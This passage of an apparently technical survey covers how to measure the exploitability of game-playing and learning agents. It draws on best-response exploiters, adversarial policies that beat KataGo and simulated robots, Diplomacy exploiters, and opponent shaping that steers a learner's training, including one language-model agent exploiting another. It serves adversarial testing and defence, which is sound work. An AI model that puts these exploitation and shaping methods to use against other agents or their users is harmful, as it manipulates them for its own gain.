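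Under these assumptions, even a partner that knows everything about the agent does best by cooperating. To prove this, it is enough to check one deviation at a time, because if no single deviation is ever profitable, neither is any series of deviations. The partner gains at most *d* by cheating once. The punishment starts one step later, so the partner's loss from it must be greater than *d*/δ to outweigh that gain.

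In the prisoner's dilemma, *d* is 2 and permanent defection lowers a partner's payoff by 2/(1 − δ), so the condition holds if δ is above 1/2. At δ = 0.6, three rounds of punishment are enough. A partner that defects at every opportunity repeatedly gets 5, 1, 1 and 1, a discounted average of 2.84. Tit-for-tat fails at the same discount factor because its opponent can end the punishment after one round by cooperating, whereas amTFT punishes for a set time whatever the partner does.

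The agent's safety factor must also be large enough. Lerer and Peysakhovich say only that it should be above 1, but their proof requires it to be at least 1/δ, which is 1.67 at δ = 0.6. With a factor of 1.5, the agent would punish for only two rounds, and a constant defector would average 3.04. This hardly matters in their Coin Game experiments, where δ is 0.98 and a factor of 1.03 would be enough.

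The tested agent breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. Its policies are neural networks that only approximate the ideal ones, and it estimates the value of moves from a limited number of noisy simulations. A network can instead be trained to predict these values directly, but two cooperative players never take each other's coins, so its training data will lack the moves the agent needs to punish unless they are deliberately included.

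The tested agent also has a tolerance threshold, so it doesn't punish small gains. Its defecting policy may not be the best reply to itself. A partner that found a better reply would lose less during the punishment than the agent had calculated, so the punishment might be too short. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest training another agent against the punishing policy to estimate how well a partner could do. Their test games also had a fixed length, so a partner that knew when the game would end could cheat on the last step without being punished.

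The theorem thus shows that the design is sound but does not rule out exploits of the trained agent.

### Where calculation stops

An exact best response can sometimes be calculated even when the strategy is a neural network. In the 5 × 5 Coin Game, each player can be on any of 25 squares, and there is either no coin or one coin, in either of two colours, on any of the 25 squares. This gives 25 × 25 × 51 = 31,875 states. If the network's only input were the current grid, a tester could record what it does in every state and calculate the best response from that record.

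But a policy needs memory to cooperate conditionally, since it can't do so by seeing only the current grid, and memory makes the number of states much larger. A recurrent network might carry 100 numbers from one step to the next. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10³⁰ possible memories for each position on the grid. A tester could group similar memories together, but the result would be exact only for the simplified policy.

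Language gives an exploiter more options. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words, and a language model may respond differently to two messages that mean the same thing. A tester could calculate the best response using a short list of permitted messages, but a message not on the list might work better, so the result would be another lower bound on how well an exploiter can do.

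Even when calculation can't find the best exploit, it can give an upper limit on how much an exploiter could gain. In Trust-and-Split, for example, the limit of 5 points a round holds whatever the players say to each other.

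## How close does a learned exploiter come to the exact best response?

One way to judge a trained exploiter is to compare it with the exact best response in games where that response is known. Timbers and colleagues did this in a range of zero-sum games. Against simple policies, their exploiter usually won more than 90% of what an exact best response would win. Against strong game-playing programs, it sometimes found less than half of the weakness that another method or longer training later revealed.

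### Why the result is a lower bound

Let U(x, π) be what an opponent x earns on average against the tested policy π. A best response b(π) earns the most possible, so for any trained exploiter x,

U(x, π) ≤ U(b(π), π).

If an exploiter wins 0.3 points a game, the policy is exploitable by at least 0.3. This lower bound holds even if the exploiter was trained poorly or with a wrong model of the policy. But in the final evaluation, the exploiter must play against the real policy and see no more than a real opponent would.

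Sampling error is the only other way an estimate can be too high. Testers estimate U(x, π) from a finite number of games, and a lucky run can push the average above the true maximum. If each game's payoff is between −1 and 1, the standard error is at most 0.1 after 100 games and about 0.003 after 100,000. More games reduce this error but not the gap between the exploiter and the best response.

### How the search works

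Timbers and colleagues call their tree-search exploiter ISMCTS-BR. In each simulation, it favours moves that have done well in earlier simulations and moves that its neural network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. It then uses the value of the position where the simulation stops to update the running averages of the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the exploiter chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one. The finished games then train the network to predict both the search's choices and the final results, which improves later searches.

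Each simulation starts by drawing the other player's hidden cards, and the search can choose the wrong action if it draws them with the wrong probabilities. Suppose the exploiter holds a queen in a three-card poker game, so the other player is equally likely to hold a king or a jack. The tested policy always bets with a king and bets a quarter of the time with a jack, so after a bet, the probability of a king is 80% by Bayes' rule. If calling wins 2 points against a jack and loses 2 against a king, it loses 1.2 on average, which is worse than folding and losing 1. A search that still treated the two cards as equally likely would calculate that calling breaks even, and would call. Ordinary versions of this search don't draw from the correct probabilities, so they may never reach the exact best response, however long they run.

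The search can use an approximation of the tested policy if the policy's real probabilities are slow or impossible to obtain. The exploiter may then play worse, but its winnings against the real policy are still a lower bound on what the exact best response would win.

### Results where the answer is known

The first tests used policies that moved at random and policies from CFR+, an algorithm that approaches equilibrium play step by step. Timbers and colleagues stopped CFR+ after ten steps so that its policies still had some weakness. The games included Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes, and Scotland Yard, in which detectives chase a fugitive across a map. The table shows the exploiter's winnings as a share of the exact best response's.

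| Game | Against random play | Against CFR+ stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 98% | – |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 97% | 99.9% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 95% | 95.7% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 97% | 99.5% |
| Scotland Yard, four small maps | 96–99% | 94.9–99.9% |
| Limit Texas hold'em, two players | 90% | – |

Limit hold'em is by far the largest of these games, with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and the exploiter won the smallest share of the possible winnings there. Even against a policy that raises at every opportunity, whatever its cards, it won only 89% of what an exact best response would win. No-limit hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for an exact calculation, so Timbers and colleagues compared the exploiter's winnings with an upper limit on what any exploiter could win. Against the same always-raise policy, it won at least 77% of what an exact best response would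 win.

Limit hold'em also allows a comparison with *local best response*, a method that poker researchers designed by hand. Like ISMCTS-BR, it calculates the probabilities of the opponent's cards exactly, but it looks only a short way ahead. It then estimates the value of each position with a rule of thumb, typically by assuming that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand. The figures below are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, added over the two seats.

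| Tested policy | Exact best response | ISMCTS-BR | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 (100%) | 1,500 (100%) |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,270 (97%) | 2,310 (99%) |
| Plays at random | 8,800 | 7,960 (90%) | 5,690 (65%) |

Local best response does almost perfectly against the policy that always calls, because its rule of thumb describes that policy exactly. The rule is wrong about a random player, who often folds or raises, so the method misses a third of the available winnings. A hand-built exploiter's performance can therefore vary widely between test policies, depending on whether its assumptions hold.

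Results from learned exploiters also vary. In the 2020 draft of the paper, ISMCTS-BR recovered only 69% against the policy that always calls, compared with 97% in the published version. That policy is about as simple as a poker policy can be. It was the same both times, so the 28-point difference came from the exploiter's side of the test.

Where calculating the exact best response is feasible, training an exploiter is useful mainly as a check on the method. According to the draft, the exact best response in Leduc poker took 30 microseconds and the learned one took 150 seconds, 5 million times as long. In the published experiments, each run used about 128 of Google's TPU chips to play the games and four more to train the network.

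The time an exploiter takes to learn shows how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, a policy that always folds and a policy taken from CFR+ after seven steps are almost equally exploitable, at 1 and 1.01, but the exploiter took longer to learn to beat the CFR+ policy.

### Strong opponents are harder to measure

These percentages are little guide to how close an exploiter will come to the exact best response against a strong agent, because nobody can compute that response for most strong agents. Sometimes another method finds a larger exploit, which sets an upper limit on how close the first exploiter came.

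Timbers and colleagues tested their learned exploiter, ISMCTS-BR, against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit hold'em, and it won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Earlier researchers had run local best response against the original Slumbot. That method won 522 or 763, depending on the bets it could consider, but 3,763 or 4,020 when it had to check or call until the third round of betting. If the reconstruction is as exploitable as the original, ISMCTS-BR won less than a third of the most already known to be possible.

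With the same 56 bet sizes available, forbidding the hand-built method to bet in the first two rounds raised its winnings from 763 to 3,763. An exact best response could never win more by having fewer options, so the method must have been choosing badly in the early rounds, probably because its rule of thumb was least accurate there. Finding the restriction that helped required people who knew poker.

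In chess and Go, the exploiter played against agents trained by the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns by playing itself. According to the 2020 draft, the exploiter beat a chess agent that had trained on 50,000 batches of data, but not once the agent had trained on 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues attribute the later failures to the exploiter winning too rarely to learn much. The draft also reports a Go exploit that relied on how the game is scored at the end and worked however much the agent searched.

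The published Go experiments compared two agents that differed in how they had learned to evaluate positions. The first won only 23% of its games against the second but seemed less exploitable. The exploiter won about 20% of its games against the first and 40% against the second.

Timbers and colleagues then made the task easier to learn. An AlphaZero agent plays worse when it runs fewer simulations before each move, so they first trained the exploiter against an agent limited to one simulation. They raised the limit to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the usual 800. The exploiter's win rate rose to about 90%.

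The original 20% and 40% were valid lower bounds, but they missed most of the exploitability. They also don't establish which agent is more exploitable. A true figure of 90% is compatible with either bound, so the difference between them may reflect only which agent was easier to learn to beat from scratch.

### Exploiters that disagree about the same agents

Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* that rankings can also reverse when the exploiter changes. They trained agents for Diplomacy without messages, a game with up to 10⁶⁴ possible combinations of orders per turn. The game is competitive overall, but any two of its seven players can gain by helping each other.

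The exploiter, Sampled Best Response, looks one turn ahead. It samples candidate orders for its own units and a few examples of what the other six players might do. It tries every candidate against the same examples, scores the resulting positions with a neural network, and plays the candidate with the highest average score.

The quick version took candidate moves from a network that imitates human players and evaluated them with a separately trained agent. The strongest version that Anthony and colleagues found also took candidates from the tested agent and used that agent to evaluate them. They ran both versions against three agents. IBR had learned by repeatedly responding to its own latest version, while FPPI-1 and FPPI-2 had learned by responding to a mixture of all their earlier versions. The scores are the margins by which one exploiter beat six copies of the agent.

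| Tested agent | Quick exploiter, 1 example | Quick exploiter, 4 examples | Strongest exploiter, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBR | 0.008 | 0.129 | 0.341 |
| FPPI-1 | 0.107 | 0.262 | 0.364 |
| FPPI-2 | 0.021 | 0.140 | 0.411 |

With one example of the other players' moves, the quick exploiter had no measurable gain against IBR, with a margin of error of 0.009, while the strongest exploiter gained 0.341. With four examples, the quick exploiter gained almost twice as much against FPPI-1 as against FPPI-2, but the strongest exploiter gained most against FPPI-2.

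The two versions also lead to different conclusions about whether training made the agents safer. The quick exploiter's margin fell as training went on, while the strongest exploit hardly changed. A falling margin in other studies is therefore hard to interpret. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), for example, trained exploiters against saved versions of an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The exploiters earned about 1.0 a round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. The agent may have lost most of its weaknesses, or it may have kept some that this type of exploiter could no longer find.

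Anthony and colleagues still see a use for the quick version because people could exploit earlier Diplomacy programs after only a few games. A weakness that shows up quickly may therefore matter more in practice than one that requires inside knowledge of the agent. They also warn that a group of agents can score well on the quick version without playing well, for instance by following a fixed plan and uniting against anyone who departs from it.

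### Training several exploiters

Because every exploiter gives a lower bound, a tester can train several and keep the highest result. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, used this method on two games too large for exact calculation, Battleship on a 5 × 5 board and Goofspiel with 13 cards. They froze each agent, trained ten PPO exploiters for each seat with different random seeds, and played 100,000 games with each exploiter. They then added the best results from the two seats. They repeated this for ten separately trained copies of each agent, so each average they report is based on 200 exploiters.

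Taking the highest of ten scores overstates how well the best exploiter does, but with this many games the effect is tiny. If all ten exploiters were equally good, the highest score would be about 1.5 standard errors too high, or 0.005 for payoffs between −1 and 1. With only 100 games each, it would be about 0.15 too high, which could make a policy look exploitable when it isn't. Testing the chosen exploiter again on new games removes the bias.

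Holeček and Lisý call their figure a budgeted lower bound and compare agents only when the exploiters had the same amount of training, 3,000 update steps. In Goofspiel, the figure was 0.168 for their own method and 0.356 for the same learning algorithm without the model of the game, yet there was no clear difference in win rate when the agents played each other. Equal training makes such comparisons fairer but not conclusive, because the ranking of the Go and Diplomacy agents also changed, or might have changed, when the exploiter improved.

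Ten runs of one algorithm protect against an unlucky start, but they may all miss an exploit that the algorithm is bad at finding. For games with large populations of similar agents, *Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) instead uses three methods: PPO, REINFORCE (a simpler policy-gradient method) and a greedy exploiter. It reports the highest result as a lower bound. PPO and the greedy exploiter each recovered at least 97% of what REINFORCE found on two of the benchmarks, and 94% on the third. This agreement makes it less likely that the methods missed a large exploit because of one algorithm's quirks, though all three could have missed the same one.

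*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one PPO exploiter against each policy and uses its success rate as the policy's exploitability. The exploiter learned to win more than half its games against every policy, and 99% against one. One successful exploiter is enough to show that a policy has a weakness, so all of the policies had one. Training more exploiters could only have raised the figures.

### Measuring against a known ceiling

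When the exact best response is known, researchers can also report an exploiter's winnings as a share of what the best response would win. This is useful when the tested policies differ in how much they can lose. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent to recognise weak poker players from their earlier hands and exploit them. Against unfamiliar opponents in Kuhn poker, a very small version of the game, the agent's average winnings looked flat throughout training, but its winnings as a share of the most it could win from each opponent rose steadily.

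Suppose one opponent can lose at most 1 point a hand and another at most 0.05. If an agent keeps winning 0.6 from the first and improves from 0.01 to 0.04 against the second, its average winnings rise only from 0.305 to 0.32. But the percentage it wins of each opponent's maximum loss, averaged over the two opponents, rises from 40% to 70%.

The percentage of the exact best response's winnings that a learned exploiter achieves becomes unreliable when those winnings are close to zero. Timbers and colleagues noticed this when they ran CFR+ for longer. As the policies approached equilibrium, trivial differences in winnings became large differences in percentage. Reporting both the winnings and the percentage is therefore safest.

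### What carries over to social dilemmas

An exploiter's share of the best response's payoff needs more careful interpretation in a social dilemma, because cooperating already earns a lot. Against tit-for-tat with a discount factor of 0.6, the best response earns 3.125 a round. An exploiter that only cooperates earns 3, which is 96% of that payoff, though it has found no exploit. The exploiter without memory earns 3.017, which is 97% of the payoff but only 13% of the possible gain over cooperating. The percentages in the zero-sum tests measured winnings beyond what perfect play would allow, so the fair comparison is with the exploiter's share of the possible gain.

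The lower bound also applies to that gain, provided the tester knows accurately what cooperating would earn. The bound is never below zero, because if a trained exploiter earns less than a cooperator would, the tester can use the cooperator as the better approximation to a best response.

An exploiter trained for its own payoff might hurt the tested policy more or less than an exact best response would. At the same discount factor, tit-for-tat would lose 2.4 a round to an exploiter that settled for constant defection, but 1.125 to one that found the alternating strategy, which earns the exploiter more. So the loss measured in such a test shows that some opponent can do that much damage, but it is not a lower bound on the loss that a perfectly self-interested opponent would cause.

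Timbers and colleagues' results all come from zero-sum games, so their percentages can't be applied directly to cooperative strategies. In Sandholm and Crites's experiments with tit-for-tat, a social dilemma, all 1,900 learners reached the best response, but each had only eight numbers to estimate. The neural-network exploiters that Morri and colleagues trained against a cooperative agent did less well on problems that are also easy to solve by hand. They achieved 70% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma and none of it in the traveller's dilemma. These figures are averages from the end of training, when the agents may still have been trying out moves, so they probably understate what the exploiters had learned.

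A more demanding calibration would take little compute. A computer can almost instantly find the exact best response to a conditional cooperator that remembers two or three rounds, and these strategies range from highly exploitable to barely exploitable. Training a neural-network exploiter against a few hundred of them would show what share of the possible gain it usually finds, and how small the gain has to be before it learns to cooperate instead.

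## Why can a trained exploiter miss an exploit that exists?

An exploiter that learns to cooperate has not necessarily found the best response. Its training may never have reached a more profitable strategy. The tester may also have given it the wrong reward, too little information, or a different game from the one real opponents will play. Each problem has a remedy, which usually requires more computation.

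### Exploits that exploration seldom reaches

An exploiter can reinforce only behaviour it has tried. Suppose an exploit becomes available only after 20 particular moves, each a choice between two options. An exploiter that chooses at random would get all 20 right once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts on average. It would need about 3.1 million attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and a single success may not change a neural network's behaviour much.

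Retaliation makes an exploit harder to find. For example, a version of tit-for-tat might give up after ten defections in a row and then cooperate for ever, whatever the other player does. An opponent that always defects gets 5 in the first round, 1 in each of the next nine, and 5 in every later round. At δ = 0.96 this averages 3.82 a round, 0.82 more than it would get by cooperating.

A learner that tries the exploit but stops too early scores worse than if it hadn't tried. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation loses it 0.88 points in total, and each further defection, up to the ninth, lowers its score by another 1.4 to 1.8. Stopping after nine loses about 13 points, while defecting throughout gains about 20. Early training therefore teaches the learner to defect less, which makes the exploit even harder to find. In a 25-round game, a player who defects half the time has about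 a 1 in 120 chance of defecting ten times in a row, but the chance falls to about 1 in 700 million for a player who defects 10% of the time.

Exploiters have got stuck in practice too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained a series of exploiters against successive versions of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Three versions looked safer because the exploiters trained against them won relatively few games. But the last exploiter in the series could beat every version. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three earlier exploiters had settled on poor strategies that small changes couldn't improve.

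Comparing an exploiter with ordinary pre-trained opponents can reveal that it missed an exploit. In a simulated sumo contest, the best of Gleave and colleagues' five exploiters won only 62% of its games against one tested policy and 45% against another. The pre-trained opponents won more often, so the exploiters had missed a better response.

### Curricula, search and warm starts

A new exploiter may lose so often to a strong opponent that it learns almost nothing, as happened with the stronger chess agents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) avoided this by using a *curriculum* in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their exploiter first played an early version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. It also used tree search, with KataGo's network predicting KataGo's replies.

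The exploiter learned to trick KataGo into ending the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's strongest version when that version played without search. Training the exploiter took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The exploiter found this easy exploit but missed a more serious one. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the exploiter lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a new exploiter against the patched program, and it learned to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture the group. The new exploiter also won all 1,000 games against the original program, which played without search, so this weakness had been there from the start. Finding it took 2,223 processor-days, 109 times as many as the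 first exploit. A tester who wants to find more than the easiest exploit may therefore have to block each exploit found and train again.

A curriculum needs easier opponents whose weaknesses resemble those of the tested policy. Wang and colleagues found that attacks that worked against an early version of KataGo often failed against later ones. For the version of tit-for-tat that gives up after ten defections, the ideal curriculum would start with a version that gives up after two and slowly raise the number. But a tester could design that curriculum only if they already knew the weakness.

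With a *warm start*, the exploiter begins as a copy of one that has beaten a similar policy. This saves training but may make it learn the same exploit again. To encourage variety, Tseng and colleagues started two exploiters from a copy of an older exploiter saved early in its training. One found a new exploit, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of its games. The other found another way to capture ring-shaped groups. Training each one took about 5% or 6% of the computation used to train the program it beat.

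### What the exploiter's reward leaves out

An exploiter can also miss an exploit because using it would not increase the exploiter's reward. The three obvious choices of reward are the exploiter's own payoff, the tested policy's loss, and the difference between their payoffs.

| Reward | What it can miss | What it can wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Damage that brings the exploiter no gain, such as constant defection against win-stay lose-shift without discounting | Higher earnings from better play that also helps the partner |
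| Tested policy's loss | Profitable cheating that does less damage, such as alternating against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.6 | Damage that a self-interested opponent would avoid because it costs too much |
| Payoff gap | The same alternating strategy, because constant defection opens a wider gap | Finishing ahead of the partner when both would have earned more by cooperating |

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, compared these rewards in the strategy game StarCraft II. Their agents earned points for collecting resources, destroying enemy units and winning. Exploiters trained for their own payoff won up to 31% of games on average, while those trained for the payoff gap won up to 98%. Exploiters trained only to reduce the tested policy's reward never won or drew. They may have learned to lose quickly because that gave the tested policy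 less time to collect points.

These results don't show that the payoff gap is always the better reward, because Guo and colleagues counted wins. An agent trained for its own payoff might have earned many points without winning.

Their contest between four-legged sumo robots shows the effect of the reward more clearly. The winner gets 1,000 points and the loser gets −1,000, but both get −1,000 for a draw. The game is a draw if a robot falls out of the ring without touching its opponent. An exploiter trained to maximize the gap between the players' payoffs learned to jump out of the ring, which got it the same score as losing but stopped its opponent from winning. An exploiter trained to maximize its own payoff had no reason to prefer a draw to a loss, and it didn't learn to do this.

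A tester can also try rewards between these extremes. If the exploiter earns *e* and the tested policy earns *p*, the reward can be *e* − λ*p*, where λ is how many points the exploiter would give up to lower *p* by one. Setting λ to 0 rewards only the exploiter's own payoff, and setting it to 1 rewards the gap between the two payoffs. With a very large λ, only the tested policy's loss matters.

Against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.96, cooperating remains the best response until λ reaches about 0.81, so only a fairly spiteful opponent would attack it. Against win-stay lose-shift without discounting, any λ above 0 makes constant defection better than cooperation. Reporting the λ at which an exploiter stops cooperating would show how spiteful an opponent must be to attack a policy. This requires a separate training run for each value of λ and access to the tested policy's payoffs. Guo and colleagues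 tried weights from 1 to 4 and found little difference, but values between 0 and 1 are more informative for a cooperative strategy. Their method took about 1.4 times as long as training for the exploiter's own payoff, because it has to estimate both players' future rewards.

### When the test differs from real play

The exploiter may have the right reward but value the future differently from real opponents. Against the version of tit-for-tat that gives up after ten defections, constant defection averages 3.82 a round at a discount factor of δ = 0.96 but only 2.79 at δ = 0.9. An exploiter trained at 0.9 would be right to cooperate, but its result would not apply to more patient opponents. Ordinary tit-for-tat has the opposite problem, passing at 0.96 but failing at 0.6. Testing at a single discount factor is therefore not enough unless the tester knows how patient real opponents will be.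 Training at several values multiplies the computation needed, and high values can make training unstable, as they did in Pong.

Game length matters for the same reason. In a ten-round game against the policy that gives up, constant defection would earn 14 points, while constant cooperation would earn 30. Constant defection earns more only in games of more than 18 rounds, so a tester who shortened the games to ten rounds to save computation would miss the exploit.

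The exploiter also needs enough memory and information to use an exploit. Without memory, for example, it misses most of the gain available against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.6. An exploiter that plans ahead also needs an accurate model of the tested policy. Wang and colleagues' first exploiter modeled KataGo as choosing its moves without searching. When KataGo searched eight positions before each move, the exploiter won only 15% of games. It won 88% when it simulated KataGo's search. Simulating the search multiplies the exploiter's computation by the number of positions the tested policy searches per move, here eight.

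### Opponents with more power than the exploiter

A single exploiter can't find an exploit that requires two players. Suppose a policy cooperates only with players whom someone else vouches for. One cheat among honest players would soon lose its partners, but two cheats could vouch for each other. To test for this, researchers can train two exploiters together on their combined payoff. Training them separately may not be enough. In Welfare Diplomacy, paired exploiters that weren't designed to work together did worse than single ones. Joint training is harder because the number of joint moves is the product of the numbers of moves available to each player.

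Real opponents may also know more than the exploiter. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained exploiters against 20 frozen agents in a football video game. Some exploiters observed only the pitch, while others also observed the activity in the last layer of the tested agent's network, just before it chose an action. The exploiters with this extra information did as well after 5 million time steps as the others did after 50 million, and they reached higher final scores.

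A black-box test can therefore understate what an attacker with the weights could do, particularly if training is short. Casper and colleagues point out that developers have an advantage because they can always look inside their own agent and most attackers can't. To find out whether an opponent without that access could use an exploit found this way, the tester would have to train a black-box exploiter to imitate it.

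### Too few runs

Training depends on chance, so one run may miss an exploit that another would find. Suppose each run has the same probability *s* of finding an exploit, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs all fail is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, failure in every run is good evidence that *s* is smaller. At 95% confidence, the highest value of *s* that the runs leave open is

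1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs that found nothing | Highest success rate per run still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Piche and colleagues used eight runs against their conditional cooperators, which is too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, an exploit that nearly a third of runs would find. Ruling out an exploit that 5% of runs would find takes 59 runs. They paid $300 in fees for one run against GPT-5 nano, so 59 runs would cost about $17,700 at that rate.

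The calculation assumes that every exploiter is trained against the same policy. If a tester instead trains eight agents and one exploiter against each, the 31% limit applies to the whole procedure of training an agent and then an exploiter. The limit for each individual agent is 95%, because only one exploiter was trained against it.

The limit also says nothing about exploits that the algorithm can never find, however many runs it gets.

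A tester can learn what an algorithm is able to find by planting exploits of known size. For example, the tester could make copies of the tested policy that stop retaliating after two, four, six, eight or ten defections in a row. When added to tit-for-tat at δ = 0.96, this weakness is worth 1.85 points a round if it takes two defections to trigger, falling to 0.82 if it takes ten. If the exploiters find the weakness at six defections but never at eight, their failure against the original policy is little evidence about exploits that need longer sequences. The method requires a full set of training runs for each planted exploit, and natural weaknesses may look quite different from planted ones.

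### When the tested agent keeps learning

The deployed agent may come to differ from the frozen copy that passed the test. If it keeps learning from its games, an opponent can also influence what it learns.

In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché therefore ask whether the learning algorithm itself is exploitable. Each agent's owner chooses a learning algorithm before play begins and receives the agent's long-run average reward. Two algorithms form a *learning equilibrium* if neither owner could get a higher reward by switching to another algorithm.

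The learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT) algorithm trains one policy to maximise the sum of both players' rewards and another to minimise the other player's reward. It also predicts how a cooperative learner would behave and compares this prediction with a model fitted to the other player's actual moves. If the prediction fits those moves clearly worse than the model does, L-TFT switches to the punishing policy for a limited time.

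Clifton and Riché tested L-TFT in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Two L-TFT agents learned to cooperate. When L-TFT played a *naive learner*, which treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment, both ended up defecting. The naive learner never learned to cooperate, but its owner would have received a higher payoff by choosing L-TFT, and a learning equilibrium requires this kind of deterrence.

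In the Coin Game, L-TFT again cooperated with itself and punished a naive learner, which earned less than an L-TFT agent does when paired with another. But L-TFT's payoffs against the naive learner were also very low. The punishment works as a deterrent if owners choose their algorithms with L-TFT in mind. If L-TFT faces naive learners anyway, punishing them greatly reduces its owner's payoff.

Clifton and Riché prove that an algorithm similar to L-TFT forms a learning equilibrium when each player can check whether the other is following the cooperative algorithm. The proof also assumes that early mistakes have no permanent effect, an assumption they call unrealistic. In the experiments, L-TFT had to infer whether the other player was cooperating, and it faced only one other kind of learner. The results don't rule out that a more sophisticated algorithm could exploit L-TFT.

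### Steering another agent's learning

*Opponent shaping* is one way to look for such an algorithm. The exploiter, here called a shaper, chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what the other agent learns. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, train a shaper called M-FOS as follows:

1. The other agent, which is still learning, starts with a random policy.

2. The two agents play an episode, which is a whole repeated prisoner's dilemma.

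3. The learner updates its policy using its own algorithm, and M-FOS chooses its policy for the next episode.

4. After 100 episodes, M-FOS updates the rule by which it chooses policies, to increase its total reward over all 100. The process then starts again with a new random learner.

M-FOS is trained on its total reward over all 100 episodes, so it can take lower rewards early on to make the learner more cooperative later. Lu and colleagues tested it against a naive learner and against LOLA, an algorithm that accounts for how its opponent will learn from the next update. They trained M-FOS both with PPO and with a genetic algorithm. The payoffs are the same as in Clifton and Riché's prisoner's dilemma, where a player who defects on a cooperator gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3.

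| Learner | M-FOS trained with | M-FOS earns | Learner earns | Exploiter's gain | Learner's loss | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | PPO | −0.51 | −2.14 | 0.49 | 1.14 | 1.63 |
| LOLA | Genetic algorithm | −0.73 | −2.09 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| LOLA | PPO | −1.03 | −1.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

M-FOS played tit-for-tat against the naive learner until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between extorting it and simply defecting. The learner changed its policy too little after each episode to catch up. Both learners earned less than the −2 they could have guaranteed themselves by always defecting.

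A test on a frozen copy of an agent could easily miss a weakness in the agent's learning algorithm. LOLA agents often learn tit-for-tat when they play each other, and a frozen tit-for-tat player passes the test if the discount factor is high enough, even though the learning algorithm that produced it is still exploitable.

The last two rows also show why repeating one algorithm isn't enough. Lu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, and with PPO, M-FOS earned about as much against LOLA as it would have by cooperating. A tester who had tried only PPO might have concluded that LOLA was safe. The genetic algorithm found the exploit, but it earned less than PPO against the naive learner (−0.75 compared with −0.51).

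In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS had direct access to the learner's policy, which few real opponents would have. In the Coin Game it had access only to past play, but still earned 44.3 while a PPO learner earned −24.6. Two copies of M-FOS earned about 20.6 each.

Shaping also works on language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduces ShapeLLM, a method in which the shaper reads a running count of past outcomes in its prompt. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The naive learner updated after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after five episodes and so could learn how its behaviour affected the learner.

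Two naive learners ended in mutual defection, earning 1 a round each. When a shaper played a learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner earned 0.10. Compared with mutual cooperation, which pays 3 each, the shaper gained 0.96 and the learner lost 2.90, and the gap between their payoffs was 3.86. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply at first, held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. Giving an ordinary learner a similar summary of past play did not produce the same effect, so the extra information alone does not explain the result.

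Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model, which chose between two one-word moves and could not send messages. Larger models might be harder to steer, or better at steering others. Shaping can also help both players. In the stag hunt, naive learners usually ended up with the safe but lower-scoring outcome and averaged 1.30, while a shaper and a learner scored 3.96 each.

The simplest defence is to deploy the same frozen policy that passed the test. Gleave and colleagues note that this is standard practice for safety-critical systems, though it means the agent can't adapt to new conditions. If the agent has to keep learning, the tester needs to leave its learning switched on and train a shaper against it. This takes much more computation, because the learner has to make many updates for each one the shaper makes (five in ShapeLLM and 100 in M-FOS).

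## Does training against exploiters protect a policy from new ones?

Researchers have trained policies against their exploiters mostly in competitive games, where the retrained policy usually beats the old exploiter but loses to a new one. In games that reward cooperation, this training can also make a policy less cooperative.

### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues trained exploiters that beat simulated robots without playing well. In the game where one robot tries to stop another from reaching a line, the exploiter fell to the ground in a contorted posture and never stood up, which was enough to destabilise the runner.

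To find out why this worked, the researchers replaced the exploiter's position in the runner's observations with a typical starting position. The runner had lost 86% of its games against this exploiter, but it won 99% when it couldn't see where the exploiter was. The exploiter was therefore winning by influencing what the runner saw, not by blocking its way. But hiding the opponent is a poor defence, because it raised a normal opponent's win rate from 47% to 78%.

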